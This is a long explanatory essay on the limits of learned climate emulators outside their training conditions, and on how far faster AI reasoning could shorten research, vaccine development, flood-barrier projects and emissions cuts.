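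ACE2-SHiELD, one of the ACE models, could not learn the separate effects of sea temperature and carbon dioxide because both rose together in its training simulations of 1940 to 2020. When researchers gave it the observed sea temperatures but held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level, its warming trend was unrealistically weak, while the physics-based model warmed clearly under the same conditions. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) also reports that when the sea was made warmer everywhere without a matching change in carbon dioxide, the network predicted that the land would cool.

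Another version, ACE2-SOM, was trained on climates that had fully adjusted to one, two or four times the recent level of carbon dioxide. Its ocean was a single layer that stores heat but has no currents. When researchers suddenly quadrupled the carbon dioxide, the simulated atmosphere reached its fully adjusted state within about 90 days, far ahead of the ocean, which violated conservation of energy. The air should have warmed gradually along with the ocean.

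*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in a wider comparison of eight AI models from six groups. The models learned from the years 1979 to 2014 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. Given sea temperatures up to 2024, they reproduced the recent climate about as well as a conventional model, though some underestimated the warming. But when the sea was 2 or 4 degrees warmer everywhere, their predictions diverged, so at least some must be wrong, though nobody knows the correct answer for such a world.

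The AIMIP rules didn't allow carbon dioxide as an input. It rises so steadily that a network can infer the date from it and memorise when events happened, such as strong El Niños (periods when the tropical Pacific is unusually warm). The results therefore show how poorly networks trained only on the recent past cope with a warmer sea, but not how well they could do with better training data.

*Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (Navarro, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested three other networks trained only on the years up to 2014. Their rainfall errors grew by up to 8.44 percent in a scenario with extreme emissions. This is weak evidence, because even under familiar conditions the networks' errors were about three to five times those of the best emulators.

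### Missing the heaviest rain

Rare events are hard to learn even in an unchanged climate. HiRO-ACE's rainfall closely matches X-SHiELD's up to the 99.99th percentile, or about 500 mm a day. A single place would have a six-hour period that wet about once in seven years. At the 99.9999th percentile, or about once in 700 years, HiRO-ACE produces 73 percent as much rain as X-SHiELD.

The storm the barrier has to withstand, which has a 1 percent chance of striking in any year, falls between these two levels. The percentiles combine data from most of the globe, so the error on one coast could be larger or smaller. Many of the heaviest downpours are small storms over tropical seas, which look like ordinary moderate rain on a 100 km grid. HiRO's input therefore contains little information about which moderate patches should contain an extreme storm. The learned version of E3SMv3 also underestimates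 the rarest tropical rain.

Storm surges are a further difficulty because they depend on wind and air pressure, and HiRO produces only rainfall. AI weather models trained on ERA5 also tend to get the strength of tropical cyclones wrong, because ERA5 has the same problem. Beucler and colleagues show that a small additional network can correct much of this error in forecasts. For the barrier, someone would have to build and test a similar correction for storms in a warmer climate.

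### Training on conditions that never occur together

Clark and colleagues repaired the ACE models by changing the data. They ran nine five-year simulations in which the sea warmed by one degree a year while carbon dioxide jumped to a new level every 30 days. The new level was

$$X = 2^{n} X_0$$

where *n* is a random number between −2 and 2, and the central level *X*<sub>0</sub> is one, two or four times the recent concentration. Carbon dioxide could therefore be anywhere from a quarter to four times the central level, whatever the temperature of the sea. Nothing like this happens in nature, but it breaks the link between the two causes.

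They trained a new model, ACE2S-SHiELD+, on a mix of these simulations and part of the earlier training data, and added a correction that keeps the atmosphere's total energy in balance at every step. The new model gives realistic results in all three situations where its predecessors failed, none of which was in its training data. It is also about as accurate as its predecessors were on their own best tests. It trained on about 25 percent fewer samples than either of them, so the greater variety of the data evidently mattered more than the amount.

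The extra simulations had a 100 km grid, so they needed little computation. But only a physics-based model could have produced them, because nobody can change the real atmosphere in this way. Networks that add local detail seem to need similar training data. Beucler and colleagues cite a comparison in which networks trained only on past conditions could underestimate future changes, while networks also trained on warmer climates did better.

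### How well they handle unseen climates

Even before the repair, ACE2-SOM reproduced a new climate with three times the recent carbon dioxide, including its heaviest rain, more accurately than a 400 km version of the physics-based model did. This test was easier than the sudden quadrupling because the new climate lay between two that the network had been trained on.

Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, trained a neural network ocean model on simulations of the pre-industrial climate and then gave it the surface conditions of 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit was slightly different. The network produced the right large-scale pattern of change near the surface and the right shifts in the seasons, but the changes were too weak. It also missed the slow changes in the deep ocean, which matter for long projections.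 The test was fairly mild because at most 0.01 percent of values fell outside the training range, compared with up to 0.7 percent in a simulation with twice the carbon dioxide.

Hybrid models are meant to avoid such errors by using physical equations wherever these are known. Google's NeuralGCM, for example, calculates the large-scale movement of air from equations and uses a neural network for smaller processes such as clouds. CliMA, a climate model developed by a group centred on the California Institute of Technology, uses a learned model for snow within equations that conserve water and energy. Snow is well suited to a learned model because the conditions that a warmer world will bring to one place probably already exist at another latitude or altitude.

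Hybrid models can be unreliable outside their training conditions even though they include physical equations. When Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tested hybrid emulators on seasons missing from the training data, the emulators' errors grew considerably. Splitting the networks into parts that matched physical processes made this increase smaller and only slightly reduced accuracy under familiar conditions.

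The same researchers tested whether a change of season can substitute for a change of climate when evaluating models. They trained up to 200 small networks to predict rainfall, once on cooler seasons and once on the years 1979 to 1988. In three of four regions, the networks that predicted rainfall better in the warmer seasons also tended to predict it better in 2019 to 2025. A developer can therefore use existing records to reject some unreliable models without waiting decades. Passing the test doesn't prove that a model will be right about 2070, when the ocean and the carbon dioxide level will both have changed much more.

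### Matching a simulation is not matching the Earth

The forced response is the change in climate caused by an outside influence, such as added carbon dioxide. There is only one historical example of the slow forced response. Greenhouse gases, air pollution and land use all changed during the same decades, and nobody can rerun the twentieth century with only one of them changed. Researchers can change just one in a simulation, but passing the resulting tests only shows that a network agrees with the simulation.

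The average sea surface temperatures in the learned version of E3SMv3 typically differ from those in E3SMv3 by 0.62 degrees, while E3SMv3's differ from observations by 1.13 degrees. For rainfall, the differences are 0.19 and 1.04 mm a day. Even a perfect copy of E3SMv3 would therefore keep the larger error. Running the copy a thousand times would estimate E3SMv3's predictions very precisely, but it wouldn't bring them any closer to the real climate.

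Nobody can compare physics-based models with the climate of 2070 either, and these models still give different estimates of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Fast emulators have had little practical use so far. *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (Schmidt, Benson and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of the 60 papers that had cited ACE2 by mid-June 2026 had used it in a concrete practical application, though ACE2 had been published only recently.

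### Better reasoning or more observations

A superintelligent system could build and run emulators quickly, but it would still have to find out how the real climate responds. One view is that existing data and theory contain much of this knowledge, but people haven't yet extracted it. An experiment on the effects of carbon dioxide supports this view.

Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators*, used a version of ACE trained on 40 simulated years with greenhouse gases fixed at 2010 levels. At each step, a physics program calculated the heating from extra carbon dioxide, and the researchers added it to the network's prediction. The standard network gave the wrong change in rainfall. They then redesigned it to predict rain at each place from the column of air above it and the air nearby, instead of from the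 whole globe. Trained on the same data, the new network matched the physics-based model's average change in global rainfall over the following month. It also did so with eight times as much carbon dioxide, though its regional patterns agreed less closely.

The data had therefore already contained enough information, but a better design had been missing. A far more capable system might find many such designs. It could also compare records of past climates, seasons and regions more thoroughly than people have, and use theory to separate causes that changed at the same time. For clouds, it could run very fine simulations of small volumes of air and learn from the results, as CliMA's developers already do. Acquiring some of the missing knowledge would then take computing time instead of decades of observation.

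The opposing view is that some facts about the climate can't be worked out from the existing record, however well a system reasons. The rainfall experiment covered only the first month, before the sea had time to warm. Mahesh and colleagues point out that the slow changes, which depend on decades of ocean warming, have no recent historical equivalent. If two theories fit every available measurement but predict different rainfall for 2070, more thought about the same measurements can't show which is right. Deep-ocean changes and how much carbon soils and forests will absorb are likely examples, because both happen slowly and people don't have exact equations for living things.

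Both views are probably right about different parts of the problem. The physics of radiation and moving air is well known, so better methods and more computation could improve predictions that depend mainly on that physics. Where the theories fit the same evidence, a capable system could work out which new measurement would best distinguish between them. A few months of aircraft flights might settle a question about clouds, while one about the deep ocean could take decades. The coastal authority has until the end of next year, so it would have to design the barrier for a range of possible answers to the questions that take longer to settle.

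## From a computed answer to a practical effect

Once the coastal authority has a projection it trusts, engineers still have to design the barrier and contractors have to build it, and nobody is safer until they finish. The benefit of faster computation therefore depends on how much of the total wait is spent computing, and on whether a better answer would shorten design and construction.

### Removing one year in ten

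Suppose the authority also wants a second barrier further along the coast. The table gives invented times, in years, for three versions of the project:

| Stage | Original plan | Instant computation | Twice as much computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and simulation | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Seabed surveys and scale-model tests | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Permits and public hearings | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Construction | 5 | 5 | 3 |
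| Trial operation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Removing the year of reasoning and simulation shortens the project from ten years to nine, making it only 1.11 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law applied to calendar time. In the last column, the system instead spends an extra year comparing designs and finds one that needs fewer scale-model tests and that contractors can assemble from sections made in a dry dock. The project then finishes in eight years, 1.25 times as fast as planned, although computation takes twice as long. The system might also find that raising the existing sea walls would protect the town just as well and take two years.

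The time any system can save is limited, but the time a project spends on computation is a poor measure of how much time better computation could save.

### Does a fast thinker have to wait for experiments?

In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the title word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagines a smarter-than-human AI appearing in February 2045 and expects "not much" to happen the next day. He argues that reading everything published about ageing wouldn't tell it how cells age, because nobody has done enough of the experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Simulated cells would run faster, but researchers would still have to check them against real cells, at the real cells' pace. Kelly does expect such an AI to speed up science, but not instantly.

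In one scenario Kelly dismisses, an AI solves protein folding within hours. AlphaFold 2 has made that part of the scenario realistic, but it relied on decades of laboratory measurements, the kind of slow work he had in mind.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this argument in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They accept that experiments would slow down a fast thinker, and compare the problem to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, which makes the whole trip only 2.5 times as fast. But they think a very capable reasoner would need far fewer slow experiments than people do. It could notice that existing measurements already answer the question, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It could also combine several experiments into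 one and separate the results afterwards, or build equipment that runs experiments faster.

A superintelligent system could also run many quick, unreliable tests at once. Suppose a test on cells is right 70 percent of the time about whether a drug works. The majority result of 15 such tests would be right 95 percent of the time if their errors were independent. But if the tests go wrong because a dish of cells has no liver to break down the drug, repeating them doesn't help.

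Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Human Genome Project, which finished in 13 years instead of the planned 15. Its scientists mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using improved methods. At that pace the whole job would have taken less than four years, so most of the time was spent reaching the point where fast work was possible. A superintelligent system might reach that point much sooner, though developing laboratory methods also takes experiments.

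Their other main example is general relativity. Einstein's theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested it during the 1919 eclipse, so careful physicists didn't need to wait for that test. Gravity is an unusually favourable case, because a few equations describe it everywhere, while a living cell has thousands of interacting parts. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) has evidence from a messier subject, political forecasting. In one contest, the best participants were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. Most of them had no special expertise in the questions, so they seem to have got more out of information available to everyone.

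Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest building something that works whichever theory is right. For example, the coastal authority could lay foundations strong enough to carry a higher wall later. That costs more now, but it lets engineers choose the final height after decades of further observations.

### How much acceleration is left

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, estimates how much acceleration would survive these limits. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagines millions of copies of an AI system, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He lists five things that would hold them back:

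- the speed of the outside world
- a lack of data
- systems too complex or chaotic to predict
- laws, habits and other human constraints
- the laws of physics

He still expects them to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. His reason is that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of this progress, and that a shortage of talented researchers limits how often these discoveries happen. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

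Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others. A treatment that needs ten six-month rounds of animal experiments, each designed from the results of the one before, would take five years to develop even if all the thinking were instant. Ten times as many laboratories could develop ten treatments in those five years, but they couldn't finish one treatment in six months. This is why he is more open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years than to a hundred years in one.

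His estimate is a guess informed by his experience as a biologist. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a way to calculate such figures. He treats research as a set of tasks that all contribute to the result, so that slow tasks hold back fast ones. With bottlenecks as strong as those in Amdahl's law, the most that infinitely capable AI could speed up research is

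$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-s)^2}$$

where *s* is the share of current research spending that goes on the tasks AI takes over. The formula has a square because there are two gains. If tasks that take up a third of the time and money become instant and free, the remaining work takes two-thirds as long, which makes research 1.5 times as fast. Spending the freed money on the remaining tasks makes it 1.5 times as fast again, for a total of 2.25.

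About a third of research spending goes on equipment, buildings and materials, and the rest on people. The formula then gives these limits:

| Tasks that infinitely capable AI takes over | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of the non-human tasks | 1.44 times |
| All of the non-human tasks | 2.25 times |
| The same, plus 25 percent of human research tasks | 4 times |
| The same, plus 50 percent | 9 times |
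| The same, plus 90 percent | 225 times |

Amodei's forecast of roughly ten times the normal pace would require AI to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks. The larger figures are optimistic because they also assume that telescopes, microscopes and laboratory buildings stop being bottlenecks. Jones expects very large gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, but perhaps only modest ones in drug development. A study of hundreds of research fields found bottlenecks about this strong in the typical field, but it compared the contributions of human team members, so its results may not apply to machines.

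Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this formula and still expect a huge acceleration. If a system can replace most experiments with reasoning, simulation or old data, it has taken over most of the tasks, and the speed-up is one of those near the bottom of the table. The dispute is therefore mainly about how many experiments can be replaced, which the formula doesn't determine.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. It calls the slow tasks "weak links" because the scarcest task limits total output. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their later productivity growth, even with continued improvement in the machines already in use. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, yearly growth reaches only 2.5 percent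 by 2075. If it automates the whole economy as quickly as the computer industry was automating itself, runaway growth occurs around 2060. These results are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti call one of their measurements "heroic" because they asked a ChatGPT research tool which tasks people had automated in each year.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones points out that desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes one of his illustrative calculations, in which replacing all mental work raises total output by 19 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that Jones underestimates how soon automation will come. It predicts growth of at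 least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest of Jones's scenarios.

Estimates for a whole economy don't show how long a single project will take, because that project's slowest stage may be unusually easy or hard to speed up. In one well-documented medical project, the design stage was almost instant.

### A vaccine designed in two days

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Two days later, the American company Moderna and government researchers had settled the design of a vaccine. American regulators authorised it on 18 December:

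| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 2 |
| Making doses and preparing the first trial | 63 |
| Early trials, before the large one began | 133 |
| Large trial and regulators' review | 144 |
| Total | 342 |

Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved two days, or 0.6 percent of the total. The design still mattered, but researchers could finish it quickly because they had spent years studying related viruses and learning how to deliver genetic instructions to cells. Without that knowledge, the first stage might have taken many months. As Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, past experiments had already supplied most of the answer, but as Kelly would point out, those experiments had taken years.

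The large trial took time because the researchers had to wait for enough of its 30,000 volunteers to catch the virus in daily life, rather than infecting them deliberately. Half of the volunteers received a placebo, and 185 people in that group had fallen ill by the final count, compared with 11 in the vaccine group. More intelligence wouldn't have made people catch the virus sooner, although a system could have chosen trial sites where infections were about to rise.

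Governments saved time by paying manufacturers to produce doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, so deliveries began within days of the authorisation. Deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers might have given an answer sooner, but many people considered this unethical when doctors had no reliable treatment. Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved vaccines of this type in about two months instead of nine. Trial volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and the main count of illnesses began two weeks after the second dose. Even for the first volunteers, the count would have begun six weeks into those two months, leaving little time to detect infections or uncommon side effects.

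Later versions of the vaccine needed much less time. The first trials had shown how well antibody levels indicated protection, so in 2022 American regulators authorised updated boosters without another large trial. Measuring antibodies could replace a slow trial only because researchers had already completed the first ones. A superintelligent system might find more tests of this kind, though it would have to convince regulators that they were reliable.

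### Climate decisions that depend on better projections

As with the vaccine, people can't safely make some climate decisions, such as how high to build a flood barrier, until they have detailed evidence. Water companies need to know how long future droughts will last before they decide the size of a reservoir that may serve a city for a century. Plant breeders often need about ten years to develop a new crop variety, so they have to choose now what heat and rainfall it should tolerate in the late 2030s.

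Better projections help in such cases only if they might change the decision. Suppose an extra metre of barrier costs 50 million dollars, and a flood that only the higher barrier would stop would cause a billion dollars of damage. The extra metre is then worth building if the chance of such a flood during the barrier's life is above 5 percent. If existing studies put the chance between 8 and 12 percent, a more precise estimate within that range would not change the decision, because the extra metre is worth building anywhere in it. But if they put the chance between 1 and 12 percent, a better simulation could save the authority 50 million dollars or prevent a disaster.

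Computation may be most valuable for judging solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the Earth by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet in this way for a year or two, so scientists are confident about the basic effect. They are much less certain how decades of geoengineering would change regional rainfall. The only complete test would be to carry out the proposal, and natural variation could hide a change in the monsoon for many years. If the programme stopped suddenly, much of the avoided warming would return quickly. A reliable simulation would replace this test, which few people would want to run.

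This is also a hard case for learned climate models because it combines high carbon dioxide with reduced sunlight and a cooler surface, a combination absent from the records of recent decades. Developers would probably have to create it in physics-based simulations, much as Clark and colleagues did to separate the effects of carbon dioxide and sea temperature. Even a perfect projection wouldn't determine which country should decide how much to cool the planet, or who should compensate a region that lost rain.

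### Why emissions cuts don't need a better projection

The decision to cut emissions depends much less on detail. Climate models differ in how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes, but in all of them adding more causes further warming. A finer simulation could change how quickly people should cut emissions or where they should prepare for floods, but it's very unlikely to show that cutting emissions was a mistake.

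Carbon dioxide emissions are one example of harm that continues while a solution is delayed. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that people will emit 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2026, 0.4 percent less than in 2025. Solar and wind power contributed to the fall, as did the conflict in Iran, which reduced oil use. Adding deforestation and other changes in land use brings the total to 43.3 billion tonnes. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) reports that this total rose from 42.8 billion in 2025, partly because of peat fires in Southeast Asia.

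The remaining carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a chosen level. For 1.5 degrees, Gulf News puts it at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the present rate. Following the same path to zero emissions but starting a year later would add one more year of emissions at today's rate, which is 43.3 billion tonnes, or 29 percent of the remaining budget.

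A single year's effect on temperature is small but lasts for centuries. CSIRO's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2025) gives last year's budget as 170 billion tonnes for 1.5 degrees and 1,055 billion for 2 degrees. The difference of 885 billion tonnes corresponds to half a degree, so a year's emissions add about 0.024 degrees. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* shows a similar recent trend, with human-caused warming rising by about 0.27 degrees a decade and reaching 1.38 degrees in 2025.

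Suppose governments decided to wait for one more detailed simulation of the coming century. At ICON's record speed it would take 251 days, during which people would emit about 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, a fifth of the carbon budget for limiting warming to 1.5 degrees. The simulation itself would use 84 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At roughly the world's average emissions per unit of electricity, generating that would release about 38,000 tonnes, as much as people emit in 28 seconds.

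Better science can also change the estimate of the carbon budget. The estimate fell by 20 billion tonnes in a year, while people emitted more than twice that much. If both estimates count from the start of the following year, revisions must have added about 23 billion tonnes, roughly half a year of emissions. Updates of that size are useful for planning, but governments can start cutting emissions before they arrive.

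Countries can start cutting emissions now and still adopt better technology later, just as a calculation can move to a faster machine. They can build wind farms today, switch when something better arrives, and keep the benefit of the emissions they have already avoided. Amodei expects AI-assisted research to make cutting emissions much cheaper, so countries that start later might spend less. Waiting for those savings is easier to justify when the equipment is expensive and would lock a country into one technology for decades.

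### Building takes longer than computing

Most of the actions that follow take years longer than the simulations. The computing times below are the ones calculated earlier, and the construction times come from the IEA, Lovins and the history of two barriers:

| Activity | Time |
|---|---|
| A thousand fifty-year rainfall sequences from a trained learned model | less than 2 days |
| Fifty years of climate at ICON's speed | 4 months |
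| A century at ICON's speed | 251 days |
| Opening a data centre | 2 to 3 years |
| Building a transmission line in a rich country | 4 to 8 years |
| Getting a new gas turbine, ordered in 2025 | more than 6 years |
| Building London's Thames Barrier, 1974 to 1982 | 8 years |
| Building Venice's flood barriers, from 2003 to their first use in 2020 | 17 years |

If a new transmission line takes six years to build, a four-month simulation of how storms and heat will affect it takes only about 6 percent of that time, and planners may be able to run it while officials process the permits.

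A better plan could save much more time. For example, Lovins's proposal to put data centres beside underused gas plants would avoid the wait for a new grid connection. A system that searched a whole country for similar opportunities might find many sites where existing lines could carry more power. Choosing quicker projects also helps, since companies can often build a solar farm in a year or two.

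Disagreements among people can delay a project longer than construction does. London's barrier came into operation 29 years after the 1953 flood that prompted it, but building it took only eight years. Much of the rest went on studies and arguments about its design, cost and how ships would pass through it. A trusted simulation might have settled some technical questions sooner. People would still have had to agree on how much London should pay and how much inconvenience ship owners should accept, although a capable system could have suggested compromises.

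### What AI emits and what it might save

While people build cleaner power plants, AI systems add to electricity demand. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA estimated that generating power for data centres released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It expected this to reach 300 million tonnes by 2035 in its main scenario, and 500 million if AI grew much faster. Even the higher figure is a little over 1 percent of the 43.3 billion tonnes that people now emit a year.

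The IEA also estimated that existing uses of AI could cut emissions in 2035 by about 5 percent of the energy sector's total, which is several times what data centres would emit. These uses include running factories more efficiently, finding methane leaks and managing the heating of buildings. The estimate assumes businesses adopt them widely, and the IEA saw no momentum that would ensure this. The estimate also leaves out rebound effects, in which people use more of something because AI has made it cheaper. For instance, AI can help oil companies find and extract more oil.

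*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) gives a more optimistic estimate, that AI could save the equivalent of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035 in electricity, meat and dairy, and cars alone. AI's own emissions would add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes. The estimated savings are larger than the IEA's partly because they include new products as well as existing methods. The paper assumes, for example, that AI helps developers make better substitutes for meat and milk and that people then switch to them faster. Most of the range in the estimated savings comes from uncertainty about that switch, which depends on taste and price as much as on research.

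The emissions from AI are more certain than the savings. Data centres that run on fossil fuels cause emissions whether or not anyone uses AI to save energy, while the savings require farmers, drivers, factory owners and power companies to change what they do. Both studies also looked at AI roughly as people used it in 2025. A superintelligent system might find much larger savings, but it might also use far more electricity.

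Even if the estimate by Stern and colleagues is right, AI's savings wouldn't make up for much delay in cutting emissions. At 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year, the savings would take 8 to 14 years to offset the 43.3 billion tonnes from a one-year delay.
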